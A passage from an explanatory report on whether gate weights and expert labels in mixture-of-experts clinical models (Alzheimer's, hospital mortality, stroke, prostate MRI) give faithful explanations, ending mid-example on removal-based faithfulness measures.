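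For the main version of the model, Xin and colleagues set λ, the strength of the rules, to 0.5 on the Alzheimer's data and 0.01 on MIMIC-IV, so training enforced the experts' labels much less strongly on the hospital data. An auditor can confirm from the design alone that an expert never receives a view, but checking that an expert has learned to ignore a view requires replacing that view for test patients and seeing whether the output changes. Xin and colleagues report how often their experts disagree with one another, but not how often each follows its rule on test patients.

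### I2MoE on Alzheimer's and hospital data

The first clinical dataset came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study of ageing and dementia. The task was to classify people as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or demented from brain images, genetic data, clinical data and biological samples. The second was a set of 9,003 patient records from MIMIC-IV with laboratory values, notes and diagnosis codes, and the task was to predict death within a year. Xin and colleagues compared I2MoE with the multimodal transformer, a standard network for fusing views, which also served as the design of each expert:

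| | Transformer alone | I2MoE |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI, accuracy | 59.6% | 65.1% |
| ADNI, AUROC | 0.772 | 0.811 |
| MIMIC-IV, accuracy | 72.4% | 69.8% |
| MIMIC-IV, AUROC | 0.688 | 0.688 |

The improvement on ADNI is clear, though it is based on three training runs. With this transformer, results on MIMIC-IV did not improve. When the team built the experts from three other fusion methods, AUROC on MIMIC-IV rose by 0.007 to 0.044, while accuracy fell by 0.6 to 11.8 percentage points. They attribute the fall to imbalanced data, since a model less biased towards the more common outcome can rank patients better and still label fewer of them correctly.

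I2MoE's lead over the transformer on ADNI does not seem to come from its size, although it had about six times as many parameters. Without the noise rules, the same set of experts had an AUROC of 0.771, almost exactly that of the transformer alone. The rules therefore help on this dataset, whatever information each expert ends up capturing.

Other results suggest that the experts do not hold separate pieces of information. The full model beat every individual expert, but by only 2.2 per cent on ADNI and 1.3 per cent on MIMIC-IV, so at least one expert must predict almost as well alone as the full model does. Xin and colleagues also removed all the unique experts, which lowered AUROC on ADNI to 0.743. They did not remove only the shared expert or only the combined one, and they did not run removal tests on MIMIC-IV.

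Xin and colleagues asked 15 people to judge the gate weights for films rather than patients. In 70.4 per cent of the ratings, people said the weights given to the poster and plot summary mostly or completely made sense. These ratings measure how plausible the weights look, but plausible weights can still misrepresent how the model makes its predictions.

### Missing views and reconstructed evidence

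Many people in ADNI lack at least one view. Wan, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis*, count 2,380 people with clinical data but only 1,596 with genetic data. Their method, CERD, fills the gaps before it divides the evidence into shared and view-specific parts:

1. A separate network encodes each available view.
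2. For each missing view, a generator produces a substitute encoding from the views that the person does have. It learns to do this from people with complete data, by hiding one view and reconstructing it from the others.
3. A transformer and a mixture of 16 experts, of which four are active for each person, process all the views together.
4. The model pools the resulting features into a shared summary, s, and subtracts it from each view's features to obtain a view-specific cue, uₘ.
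5. The score for each diagnosis is f_S(s) + Σₘ wₘ fₘ(uₘ), where f_S and the fₘ are linear and the weights wₘ sum to one.

The parts add up exactly to the score, so the explanation is built into the model, but the names of the parts are less reliable. Suppose the pooling is an average and each view has one feature, with a value of 4 for genetics and 0 for the other three views. The shared summary is then 1, although only genetics has a nonzero value. The specific cue is 3 for genetics and −1 for each of the others, so the brain image's "specific" cue comes entirely from genetics. The third step also mixes the views before the model separates them.

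CERD had an AUROC of 0.820 on ADNI, compared with 0.800 for the best earlier method tested. Replacing the personal reconstructions with a fixed substitute lowered the AUROC to 0.803, and removing the division into parts lowered it to 0.812. Genetic and clinical data received the highest weights. Wan and colleagues call this clinically aligned, because genes reflect long-term risk and clinical measures reflect current cognition.

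Genetics was also the view most often missing. For roughly a third of people, the model reconstructed the genetic contribution from other views, so an explanation could credit a genetic test that the person never had. A longer version of the paper marks reconstructed views and treats them as less reliable. Hiding the genetic data of people who had it then reduced the share of the explanation credited to genetics from 27.5 to 16.8 per cent, so about a sixth of the explanation still referred to data that the model did not have.

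In that version, which divides the prediction differently and uses a somewhat different group of people, brain imaging ranks first on ADNI. Wan and colleagues again find the result consistent with medical knowledge, this time because Alzheimer's disease damages brain tissue. Both rankings could be right about their own models, but either can be justified medically, so agreement with medical knowledge is a weak test of an explanation. Two separately trained models also ranked imaging first, which supports the view that imaging is useful for the task but doesn't show what CERD relied on.

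### The stroke study

The clearest test of interaction experts on health records appeared in July 2026. Park, Ding and Guo (2026), in *Understanding Structured Health Data through Interaction-Aware Mixture-of-Experts*, used 129,401 adult stroke admissions from a United States database of hospital billing records, covering 2016 to 2020. The outcome was post-stroke rigidity, which clinicians defined with a list of 55 diagnosis codes. Each admission had only one structured record, so the team had to create the views, and did so in three ways:

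- **By model:** three different neural networks for tables each encoded the whole record, and each encoding became a view.
- **By clinical group:** the team divided the variables into administrative facts, procedures, diagnoses, clinical signs and indicators based on diagnosis codes.
- **By representation:** networks that stayed fixed during training encoded the record as a graph, as a table and as text.

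Each unique expert received only its own view, while the shared and combined experts received all of them. This is stricter than the original I2MoE, but it limits a unique expert to part of the record only when the views are clinical groups. When the views are divided by model, each one encodes the full record.

Park and colleagues trained each design with and without the shared and combined experts and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. These are the AUROCs:

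| Views | All experts | No combined expert | No shared expert | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By model | 0.7714 | 0.7713 | 0.7713 | 0.7713 |
| By clinical group | 0.7621 | 0.7621 | 0.7621 | 0.7622 |
| By representation | 0.7600 | 0.7600 | 0.7601 | 0.7601 |

XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.7627 on the same task. Only the design by model scored significantly higher, by 0.0087, which means it ranked about nine more pairs of patients correctly in every thousand. This small lead may have little to do with kinds of information. The three networks behind the design's views scored 0.7625, 0.7634 and 0.7626 separately, and averaging several models often helps a little. Park and colleagues do not report a plain average of the three for comparison. The design by representation had a higher F1 than XGBoost, 0.7313 against 0.7182.

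Removing the shared expert, the combined expert or both did not significantly reduce performance on any measure. Yet the gate gave these experts substantial weight in the designs by model and by clinical group, while in the design by representation it gave more weight to the unique experts. The weights alone would therefore suggest that shared and combined information mattered a great deal in the first two designs.

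The lack of any loss probably has different causes in different designs. With views by model, each unique expert can already represent any combination of factors, which leaves little for a combined expert to add. With clinical groups, the unique experts cannot compare one group with another, but the gate still receives all the groups and can use them to adjust the weights. Combinations of groups may also carry little information about rigidity in this database. The results cannot distinguish between these last two explanations.

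Park and colleagues also tested whether similar patients receive similar weights. For ten patients in the design by representation, they compared each patient's gate weights with those of its nearest neighbours and of random patients. The neighbours' weights were consistently closer, which suggests that weights do not jump suddenly between similar patients. However, the gate computes its weights from the same representation that defines the neighbours, so any reasonably smooth gate would pass this test, even if its weights were meaningless.

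The team cautions that the weights are patterns in how the model allocates its prediction, not direct clinical evidence of synergy or redundancy, because every view comes from the same record.

### What the label of a removable expert means

Park and colleagues removed experts before training, so the remaining experts could learn to compensate. The results therefore show that the task does not need a combined expert, but not whether the full model relies on the one it has. Retraining a model without urea has the same limitation, because it does not show whether the original model relied on urea.

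Masking an expert in the trained model and rescaling the other weights, as Hooman and colleagues did with their routes, would show whether that expert affects the prediction. Suppose all the experts give a patient log-odds of −1.0. Masking any one of them leaves the total at −1.0, even if its weight was 0.5. Any other split of the weights would also give −1.0, so a large weight on "combined information" would not explain the patient's risk. If the expert with a weight of 0.5 instead gave 1.0 and the others −1.0, masking it would lower the total from 0 to −1.0, and its weight would describe something that affects the prediction.

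A large effect would show that the expert matters, but not that its label is right, because the expert might simply be adding up two views. Artificial data can test the label directly, because the researcher knows which kind of information decides the outcome. In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of I2MoE on data where the answer lay only in the combination of two views. The combined expert received 16 per cent of the gate weight, less than the 25 per cent it would get from an even split among four experts. The other experts also received both views, so they could solve the problem despite being labelled for other kinds of information.

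## What a gate weight says about a decision

A gate weight is only one of the numbers that a mixture combines to produce the risk, and the gate itself depends on the patient's data. A weight of 0.9 for the laboratory expert therefore does not mean that the laboratory values account for nine-tenths of the risk.

### Weight, contribution and influence

Suppose two experts output scores, such as log-odds, and the model adds them up by gate weight:

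| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score | 0 | 5 |
| Contribution | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total score without this expert | 5 | 0 |

The total is 0.5, all of it from expert B despite B's small weight. Expert A adds nothing to the total, but its large weight limits the effect of B's high score. Switching A off and giving its weight to B would raise the total to 5, a bigger change than switching B off, which would lower it to 0.

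In general, switching off an expert changes the total by

g(F − f) / (1 − g)

where g is the expert's weight, f its score and F the total. For A, this is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 4.5. An expert whose score equals the total has no effect when switched off, whatever its weight.

Contributions also depend on where the scale starts. If both experts' scores were 2 points lower and the model added 2 at the end, every prediction would stay the same, because the weights sum to one, but A would contribute −1.8 and B 0.3. Two developers could therefore publish different contributions for effectively the same model. Probabilities have a fixed zero point, but an expert that outputs a risk of 0 still lowers the estimate even though its contribution is 0.

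A doctor often wants to know how the risk would change if the potassium level or the X-ray were different. Neither the gate weight nor the contribution measures this influence.

Gate weights can still carry information. *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion* (2017) tested a gate on artificial data in which a hidden switch determined which of two views held the useful signal, and reported a correlation of 1 between the switch and the gate. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022) compared each expert's average weight in an image classifier with its accuracy on each class of image. The correlations ranged from about 0.58 to 0.89, so the gate tended to give more weight to experts that were good at the class. But an expert that is good at a class can have little influence on a particular prediction, for instance when the other experts agree with it.

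Other work found that weights don't reliably show importance. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) describes the weights of an earlier gated network as unstable and inconsistent guides to each sensor's importance. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) studied groups of language models that work together and found that heavy routing to an expert did not imply that small changes in that expert's representation strongly affected the choice of expert.

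A gate weight is even harder to interpret when the model mixes the views before the gate. In *PQFA* (2026), a design for classifying text with images, the text and image streams exchange information before the gate weighs them. *PQFA* therefore cautions against treating the gate values as direct causal attributions to the original text and image.

### Influence through the gate

In the mixture-of-views network, each expert reads only its own view, but the gate reads them all:

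p = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) pᵢ(xⁱ)

Let z be one factor in view j, such as the potassium level in the laboratory values. The rate at which the risk changes with z, while everything else stays the same, follows from the product rule:

∂p/∂z = gⱼ · ∂pⱼ/∂z + Σᵢ pᵢ · ∂gᵢ/∂z

The first term is the direct effect, in which potassium changes the laboratory expert's output and the gate weight scales that change. The sum is the effect through the gate, which can shift weight among all the experts, including those that never receive the potassium level.

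With two views, A and B, a factor in view A has the effect

∂p/∂z = g_A · ∂p_A/∂z + (p_A − p_B) · ∂g_A/∂z

If the experts agree, the effect through the gate is zero, since moving weight between equal outputs changes nothing. For a softmax gate with scores s_A and s_B, the last factor is

∂g_A/∂z = g_A g_B · ∂(s_A − s_B)/∂z

The product g_A g_B is 0.25 when the weights are equal, 0.09 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and about 0.01 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Small changes in the data therefore affect the prediction through the gate most strongly for patients whose weights are balanced and whose experts disagree.

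A large change can matter even if the weights start far apart. Suppose expert A outputs a risk of 0.2 and expert B outputs 0.9. Something in view A then changes, and the gate lowers A's weight from 0.9 to 0.2, while A's own output stays at 0.2:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output of expert A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output of expert B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight of A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Weight of B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
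| Contribution of A | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Contribution of B | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Predicted risk | 0.27 | 0.76 |

The risk rises by 0.49 because view A changed, although both experts' answers stayed the same. View B did not change, but it supplies 0.72 of the final 0.76, so the contributions make it look responsible for the rise.

The lower weight on view A might be justified, for example if view A is an X-ray that blurred because the patient moved during the exposure. But from a display that attributes the high risk to the laboratory values, the doctor would not learn that a second X-ray could bring the estimate back down.

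A developer can separate the two effects by computing the new prediction twice. The change in the prediction is the direct effect when the weights are held at their old values, and the effect through the gate when the experts' outputs are held instead. In the example, the direct effect is 0 and the effect through the gate is 0.49. If both the output and the weight change, the two effects generally do not add up to the total change, and the remainder comes from the interaction between the two changes.

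### Gates that hardly respond to the patient

A gate can also fail in the opposite way, by giving every patient nearly the same weights. *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined the gates of 30 trained networks that mark prostate cancer on MRI scans. Each scan provides three views: a T2-weighted image and two images from diffusion imaging, which measures how water moves through tissue. Half the networks used nnU-Net, a convolutional design, and half used Mamba, which was originally made for sequences.

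The team measured how much the weights varied between patients. It then replaced each patient's weights with the averages from the training data and measured the loss in detection score, which combines AUROC for individual tumours with average precision:

| | nnU-Net | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight, T2-weighted image | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Average weight, high b-value diffusion image | 0.26 | 0.30 |
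| Average weight, diffusion coefficient map | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation between patients | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| Loss of detection score with average weights | 0.001 | 0.036 |

In nnU-Net, the weights barely varied, and replacing them changed the detection score by less than 0.01 in all 15 networks. A weight of 0.52 on the T2-weighted image therefore contains no information about the individual patient. The weights in Mamba did contain such information, because replacing them reduced the overlap between the marked and true tumour areas in all 15 networks, although the loss in detection score varied a lot between networks.

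The average weights are so similar in the two designs that a chart of them would not show this difference. Shu and colleagues suggest that the gate adds little because convolutional networks already learn to weight their input channels. They tested only this type of gate, so others may behave differently.

The average weights are also a poor guide to clinical importance. The T2-weighted image has the largest single weight, although Shu and colleagues write that the diffusion images carry the dominant signal for significant cancer. This may be partly because two views share the diffusion signal, with combined weights of 0.48 in nnU-Net and 0.53 in Mamba. The weights also multiply lists of features rather than risks, as in the route model of Hooman and colleagues, so they are not shares of the result.

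### Ways to limit the effect through the gate

One remedy is a gate that people can read, such as a linear one. Each factor then has a fixed coefficient in the difference s_A − s_B, and anyone can calculate its effect through the gate from the formula above. With a coefficient of −0.5, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and outputs of 0.2 and 0.9, a small rise in the factor increases the risk at a rate of 0.09 × (−0.7) × (−0.5) ≈ 0.03 per unit. This works for named factors such as age, but a linear gate on the pixels of an X-ray would have thousands of coefficients that mean nothing individually. A linear gate also cannot learn that a view is unreliable at both very high and very low values of a factor unless the developer adds a term for this.

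Another option is to restrict what the gate receives. *Personalized Risk Scoring for Critical Care Patients* (2016) describes a risk score that a hospital can update throughout a patient's stay. Its experts take the stream of physiological measurements as input, but their weights depend only on facts known at admission. A change in heart rate on the third day can therefore affect the risk only through the experts. A later version, *Personalized Risk Scoring for Critical Care Prognosis using Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2016), computes the weights from the admission facts by linear regression, which makes the gate readable as well. However, because the weights are fixed at admission, the model cannot give less weight to an expert that becomes unreliable later in the stay. The admission facts also affect the risk only through the gate, so an explanation that lists only the measurements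 omits them.

A gate can instead take the experts' outputs as its input. Nabian and Choudhry (2025), in *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling*, used such a gate to combine three models of air flow around cars. The gate receives the models' predictions and, optionally, the direction the car's surface faces at each point. If a clinical gate received only the two experts' risks, the jump from 0.27 to 0.76 could not happen, because neither risk changed. A developer could draw the whole gate as a chart with one expert's risk on each axis. But this gate could not detect a blurred X-ray unless the blur changed the expert's output.

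The simplest remedy is to use the same weights for every patient. The effect through the gate then disappears, and a weight of 0.3 means that a rise of 0.1 in the expert's output always raises the risk by 0.03. However, the model can no longer favour the clearer view for each patient. In the mammography experiment, that ability significantly improved the predictions only for dense tissue. For the nnU-Net models, replacing the gate's weights with their averages made the predictions barely worse. A developer can run the same test before release and keep the gate only if it improves the predictions.

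### Different splits of the same risk

The worked example at the start of the report had a risk of 0.65. Many combinations of weights and outputs give that number:

| Calculation | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

The outcome data can show whether 0.65 is a good estimate, but not which row is right for a single patient. The last row also works for a whole population. If expert A always outputs 1 and expert B always outputs 0, a flexible gate can make any prediction by setting A's weight equal to the risk, so the weight does not explain the prediction. The extra training term of Shachor and colleagues discourages this solution but does not single out one split.

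Simple formulas for the gate and experts can remove much of the freedom to vary the gate weights without changing the predictions, because the same formulas must fit all patients. *A General Theory for Softmax Gating Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts* (2023) builds on an earlier theorem to prove that if two mixtures with softmax gates and logistic experts make the same predictions everywhere, they have the same number of experts and the same gate weights, apart from the order of the experts. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) likewise gives conditions under which a mixture is unique except for the numbering of its experts.

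Even then, the gate's coefficients are not unique. *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) shows that, for experts with distinct parameters, all the gate's scores can still shift by the same amount without changing its weights. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Readers of a linear gate should therefore compare a factor's coefficients between experts rather than interpret any one of them alone.

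These guarantees assume that the experts have a simple, known form and that the predictions match for every possible patient. Neural experts are far more flexible, and a hospital has data on only a limited number of patients. If two experts learn to give nearly the same risks, almost any weights will fit.

Nabian and Choudhry showed that gate weights can be arbitrary by giving their gate an exact copy of one of its experts. The two made identical predictions, so any split of the weight between them would have produced the same result, but the gate gave them very different weights. In a hospital model, the split between two experts that had learned the same signal of kidney failure could be just as arbitrary.

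### Retraining the gate

When a hospital retrains its model, a patient's predicted risk could stay at 0.65 while the explanation moves from the first row of the table to the second. Expert A's share of the risk would fall from 86 to 69 per cent even though the patient had not changed. The AUROC would not show this, just as it showed almost no sign of the unstable groups in the cardiogenic shock study.

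Evidence from image models is mixed. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, found that the original training method could fail badly to divide a task sensibly, even on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. In *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts* (2023), a gate sent roughly 14 per cent of the training images to a different expert at the end of one training run than at the start. It often moved an image to an expert that already handled many images of the same class. Such changes during training can be improvements, and they do not show how much two finished gates would differ.

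*PRISM* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its experts learn from several existing vision models, called teachers, and the team repeated the training from different random starting points. After the team matched the experts between runs with an algorithm that finds the best overall pairing, broadly the same experts served the same teachers each time, although the deepest layer was more mixed. The teachers provide a structure that each run can recover, and hospital records may not have one. The weights for individual cases can also change between runs even when the overall pattern is stable.

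A mixture of views needs no such matching. The prostate networks also suggest that average weights can be fairly stable, since two quite different designs produced similar ones. To explain one patient's prediction, however, a developer would need to train the model several times on the same data and report how much that patient's weights and contributions vary. If the weight on the X-ray ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 while the predicted risk hardly changes, showing the weight as 0.52 is misleadingly precise.

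### Sharper and flatter gates

Some developers try to make gate weights easier to read by pushing them towards 0 and 1. They use entropy, which measures how evenly the gate spreads its weight:

H(g) = −Σᵢ gᵢ log gᵢ

With two experts and natural logarithms, the entropy H of the gate weights is 0.69 for equal weights, 0.33 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.06 for 0.99 and 0.01. Adding λH to the training error penalises even weights, so the gate learns to put most of its weight on one expert.

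A sharp gate suits models that will use hard routing. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses the penalty to make the soft weights in training resemble the single choice the model makes later. *SEER-MoE* (2024) uses it to save computation in language models, but warns that relying on one expert removes a backup and may make the model more sensitive to a wrong choice.

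Pandey, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Hecto*, wanted confident choices that people could interpret. Their model for classifying text has one expert that reads the words in order and another that reads a summary of the whole text. Training penalises entropy with a strength of 0.05 and uneven use of the experts with a strength of 0.08. These were the results with hard routing:

| Task | Cases sent to the word-order expert |
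|---|---|
| Questions that require several facts | 63.3% |
| News topics | 79.9% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 99.93% |

On film reviews, the gate's choice of expert is almost always confident, but it is almost never informative. The penalty sizes help explain how this can happen. A gate that sends everything to one expert incurs a total penalty of 0.080, and one that always weights both experts equally incurs nearly as much, 0.075. Routing that is both confident and balanced would incur 0.040, but a slight gain in prediction can outweigh that saving.

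Other developers reward entropy instead. Nabian and Choudhry did so to prevent expert collapse, and their gate then gave equal weights to the original expert and its copy. When they penalised entropy, nearly all the weight went to one expert. They describe the equal weights as reliable scores. Equal weights are a more sensible way to present two identical experts, but any other split would have fitted the air-flow data equally well, so the equal weights came from the entropy term.

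*Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (2026) makes a similar claim about people. It rewards entropy so that no subgroup monopolises an expert, and argues that this keeps the gate weights an accurate guide to how the model distributes subgroups. But if one subgroup does need its own expert, the reward makes the gate weights less likely to show it.

Some developers have added a penalty on the entropy of the gate weights and others a reward for it, both hoping to make the weights more interpretable. The effect is clearest when all the experts agree on a patient, because the prediction is then the same whatever the weights are. A penalty then pushes the weights towards 1 and 0, and a reward pushes them towards equality. When the experts disagree, prediction error limits how far either can move the weights. Peralta and colleagues chose between the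 two using accuracy on held-out data. Readers therefore need to know the entropy setting to interpret a published gate weight.

After sharpening, the gate still has influence, but mostly near the border between experts. For most patients, g_A g_B becomes small, so minor changes in the data have little effect through the gate. Near the border, the weights change more steeply, and a small difference between two patients can shift nearly all the weight from one expert to the other.

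### What makes a gate choose an expert

Even a stable, sharp gate weight does not show what the choice of expert means. People often assume that each expert has one speciality, such as elderly patients or kidney disease. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested this assumption in two language models, OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b. For each piece of a word, the gate in each layer chooses eight of 64 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B and four of 32 in gpt-oss-20b.

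The team used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into features that people can often name, such as a topic or a grammatical construction. For each expert, the team found the 20 features that best predicted when the gate would choose it. They then sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one coherent speciality would have all 20 features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss, compared with about 16.6 for random features. The experts were somewhat coherent but served many unrelated subjects. For example, one responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

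RouterInterp turns such features into a written description of each expert. To test the descriptions, a language model used them to predict whether the gate had chosen the expert in new passages, which it had in 15 per cent of cases. The descriptions did better than lists of the words most often sent to each expert, with average F1 scores of 0.49 against 0.30 for gpt-oss and 0.60 against 0.34 for OLMoE. Always answering yes would have scored 0.26. The descriptions still explained the gate's choices incompletely. In one version for gpt-oss, precision was 0.47, so more than half of the positive predictions were wrong.

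Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why unrelated subjects might share an expert, and both apply only partly to small clinical models:

- **Interference.** Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without getting in each other's way. Programming and herbs rarely meet in one sentence, but heart failure and kidney failure often meet in one patient. A linear expert also has only one formula, so two groups can share it only if that formula suits both. A neural expert has more room for separate calculations.
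- **Load balancing.** A small training batch of text may cover only a few subjects, and a penalty for uneven use then spreads each subject over many experts. A random batch of hospital patients is usually more varied. The penalty could still split a large group of similar patients, or put two small and unrelated groups together.

A clinical model with five experts must handle far more than five kinds of patient, so each expert takes several. The kinds that share an expert may be related, but ordinary training doesn't require it. In the sepsis model of Srivastava and Rajan, one group seemed to combine patients who had not had a blood-gas test with patients who had low blood pressure. A mixture of views fixes which data each expert receives, but its gate might give more weight to the notes for several reasons, such as a detailed history for one patient and a blurred X-ray for another.

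Clinical developers could use the scoring method without the autoencoders, because many of their gates take named factors as inputs. They would write a description of each expert's patients, ask someone to predict the gate's choice for new patients from that description, and compare that person's score with the score from always answering yes. The label "elderly patients" would fail this test if the gate also sent that expert many young patients with kidney disease.

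## Whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects "the true reasoning process of the model", according to a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg that Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) cite in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. In a mixture, that process is the calculation that turned the patient's record into a predicted risk, including the gate's part in it.

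### Faithful, plausible and true

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and true about the disease if the factors it names affect the illness. It can be faithful to the model without being either. The asthma coefficient in the pneumonia model was faithful to the logistic regression, but it was implausible to doctors and false about the disease. If a display had listed the patients' age and blood pressure as the reasons instead, doctors would probably have accepted that explanation, and the asthma rule would have stayed hidden.

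### The argument from structure

Developers of mixtures often argue that their explanations are faithful because of how the model is built. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, argue more generally that an inherently interpretable model gives faithful explanations because it reveals its own decision logic. Post-hoc methods lack this guarantee. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a moderately flexible model behaves.

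For a mixture, the argument runs as follows:

1. The prediction comes only from the gate weights and the experts' outputs.
2. A person can read each expert's formula, or at least knows that the expert received only certain data.
3. A person can read how the gate sets the weights.
4. The gate and the experts together therefore state how the model reached its prediction.

The conclusion follows if the conditions hold, but many designs meet only some of them:

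| Design | Readable experts | Each expert receives only its own data | Readable gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear experts with a linear gate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear experts with a neural gate | Yes | No | No |
| ExpertNet | No | No | No |
| Mixture of views with neural experts and gate | No | Yes | No |
| Neural additive model | Yes, as curves | Yes | Has no gate |
| Neural Additive Experts | Yes, as curves | Yes | No |
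| I2MoE | No | No | No |

In all of these, the prediction comes only from the experts' outputs and any gate weights. The route model of Hooman and colleagues differs because a final layer turns the weighted lists of numbers into a risk.

The argument is strongest for linear experts with a linear gate and hard routing. Ismail and colleagues call this version's explanations exact, which is true if they include the gate's scores as well as the chosen expert's formula. Zhong and colleagues note that a completely faithful explanation shows the model's logic for a whole region around a case. Here that region contains every patient the gate sends to the same expert, since the same formula applies to all of them.

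Restricting an expert's data keeps other views from affecting that expert's output, but they can still affect the gate. The restriction also does not show how the expert used its own data.

A neural gate can leave more of a prediction unexplained than it seems to. *CoCoAFusE* (2025) describes a mixture as a way to shift complexity from the experts to the gate, which gives each expert a simpler problem. A developer who replaces one deep network with ten short formulas and a neural gate may therefore have moved much of the difficult decision into the gate, which nobody can read.

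*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) uses one network to read vital signs and another to read clinical notes from MIMIC-III. The developers train the networks independently, then combine their log-odds with a logistic regression. Its coefficients are the same for every patient, so no factor can affect the prediction by changing the weights, and a reader can see exactly how much each source added to the risk. The explanation within each source is less secure because both experts are deep networks without readable formulas.

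### A faithful formula that is wrong about the data

Ismail and colleagues used artificial data with three factors to test what readable experts learn. The outcome equals x₁ for one kind of case, x₂ for another and x₃ for the rest. They trained one mixture of linear experts with a linear gate and another with a neural gate. Both gates sent most cases with outcome x₁ to expert 1, most with outcome x₂ to expert 2, and most with outcome x₃ to expert 3.

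With the linear gate, each expert's largest weight was on the correct factor. With the neural gate, expert 1's largest weight was on x₂, although x₁ determined the outcome for most of its cases. Expert 1's formula is still faithful to what that expert computed, but it is wrong about the data, and someone who took it as a finding about these cases would learn the wrong rule.

Ismail and colleagues use the example to show how readable experts can help, since a developer can spot the mistake and then replace the expert or reduce its weight. But the developer can recognise this mistake because the true rule is known. In a hospital, nobody would have that rule to check against, and an unexpected coefficient might look like a discovery about a subgroup of patients. The neural gate also gave a less clear result on a second artificial dataset, in which the pattern changed over time. It used only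 two of the three experts, while the linear gate used all three.

### Decisions hidden in a selection

An explanation can correctly name the data an expert used and still leave out how the decision was made. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) with two networks trained together. A selector reads the whole case and picks a few factors, and a predictor sees only those factors. InterpretCC's feature gating has a similar structure.

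In one test, the selector could pass only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit to the predictor, which still identified 96.0 per cent of the digits. One pixel cannot contain that much information about a digit, so the selector must have classified the digit from the full image and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a network trained separately on random selections, accuracy fell to 11.4 per cent, close to chance for ten digits. The selected pixel was the only one the predictor used, but it explained almost nothing about the decision.

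A test on chest X-rays gave a similar result. The networks had to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones, with about half the images in each class. The same method reached 75.0 per cent accuracy from a few selected patches, but a separately trained network reached only 54.0 per cent on those patches.

A selection can also leave out a factor that decides which other factors matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain who are tested for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Heart imaging is the more useful guide to the risk of death when troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be better when it is normal. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the appropriate scan and pass on only that scan, so troponin never appears in the explanation. They proved that training with a penalty on the number of factors favours this omission. On three artificial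 datasets with this structure, existing methods selected the deciding factor in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases.

These experiments were on networks that select factors, so applying their results to gates that weigh experts is an inference. But the two cases are closely parallel, because a gate over two experts with constant outputs can also make the whole decision itself. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls such a component a dominant selector, meaning that it makes an implicit decision and then steers the predictor towards it.

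Accurate predictions do not guarantee faithful explanations. In tests on artificial data, *ProtoGate* (2023) found that LSPIN, a network that selects factors for each case, could predict accurately even when its selection was relatively poor.

Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random selections of inputs, so it cannot learn to infer the answer from which inputs the selector chooses. Their method picked the deciding factor in every case on all three artificial datasets. The intensive-care model with separately trained experts has similar protection, since neither expert can adapt to the component that combines them. Shachor and colleagues' extra training term gives only partial protection, because the gate and the experts still train together.

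### Measuring faithfulness by removal

When a person cannot read the whole model, researchers test an explanation by changing the input. If the model relied on the factors that the explanation names, removing them should change the prediction. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, helped to establish two measures of this kind. For a prediction p from record x, they are:

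comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the named factors)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(x with only the named factors)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the named factors should lower the prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those factors should nearly preserve it. Some papers, including the one by Hsia and colleagues, reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

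Both results depend on how many factors count as named. Researchers therefore rank the factors, repeat the test with different shares of them and average the results. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 0.80:

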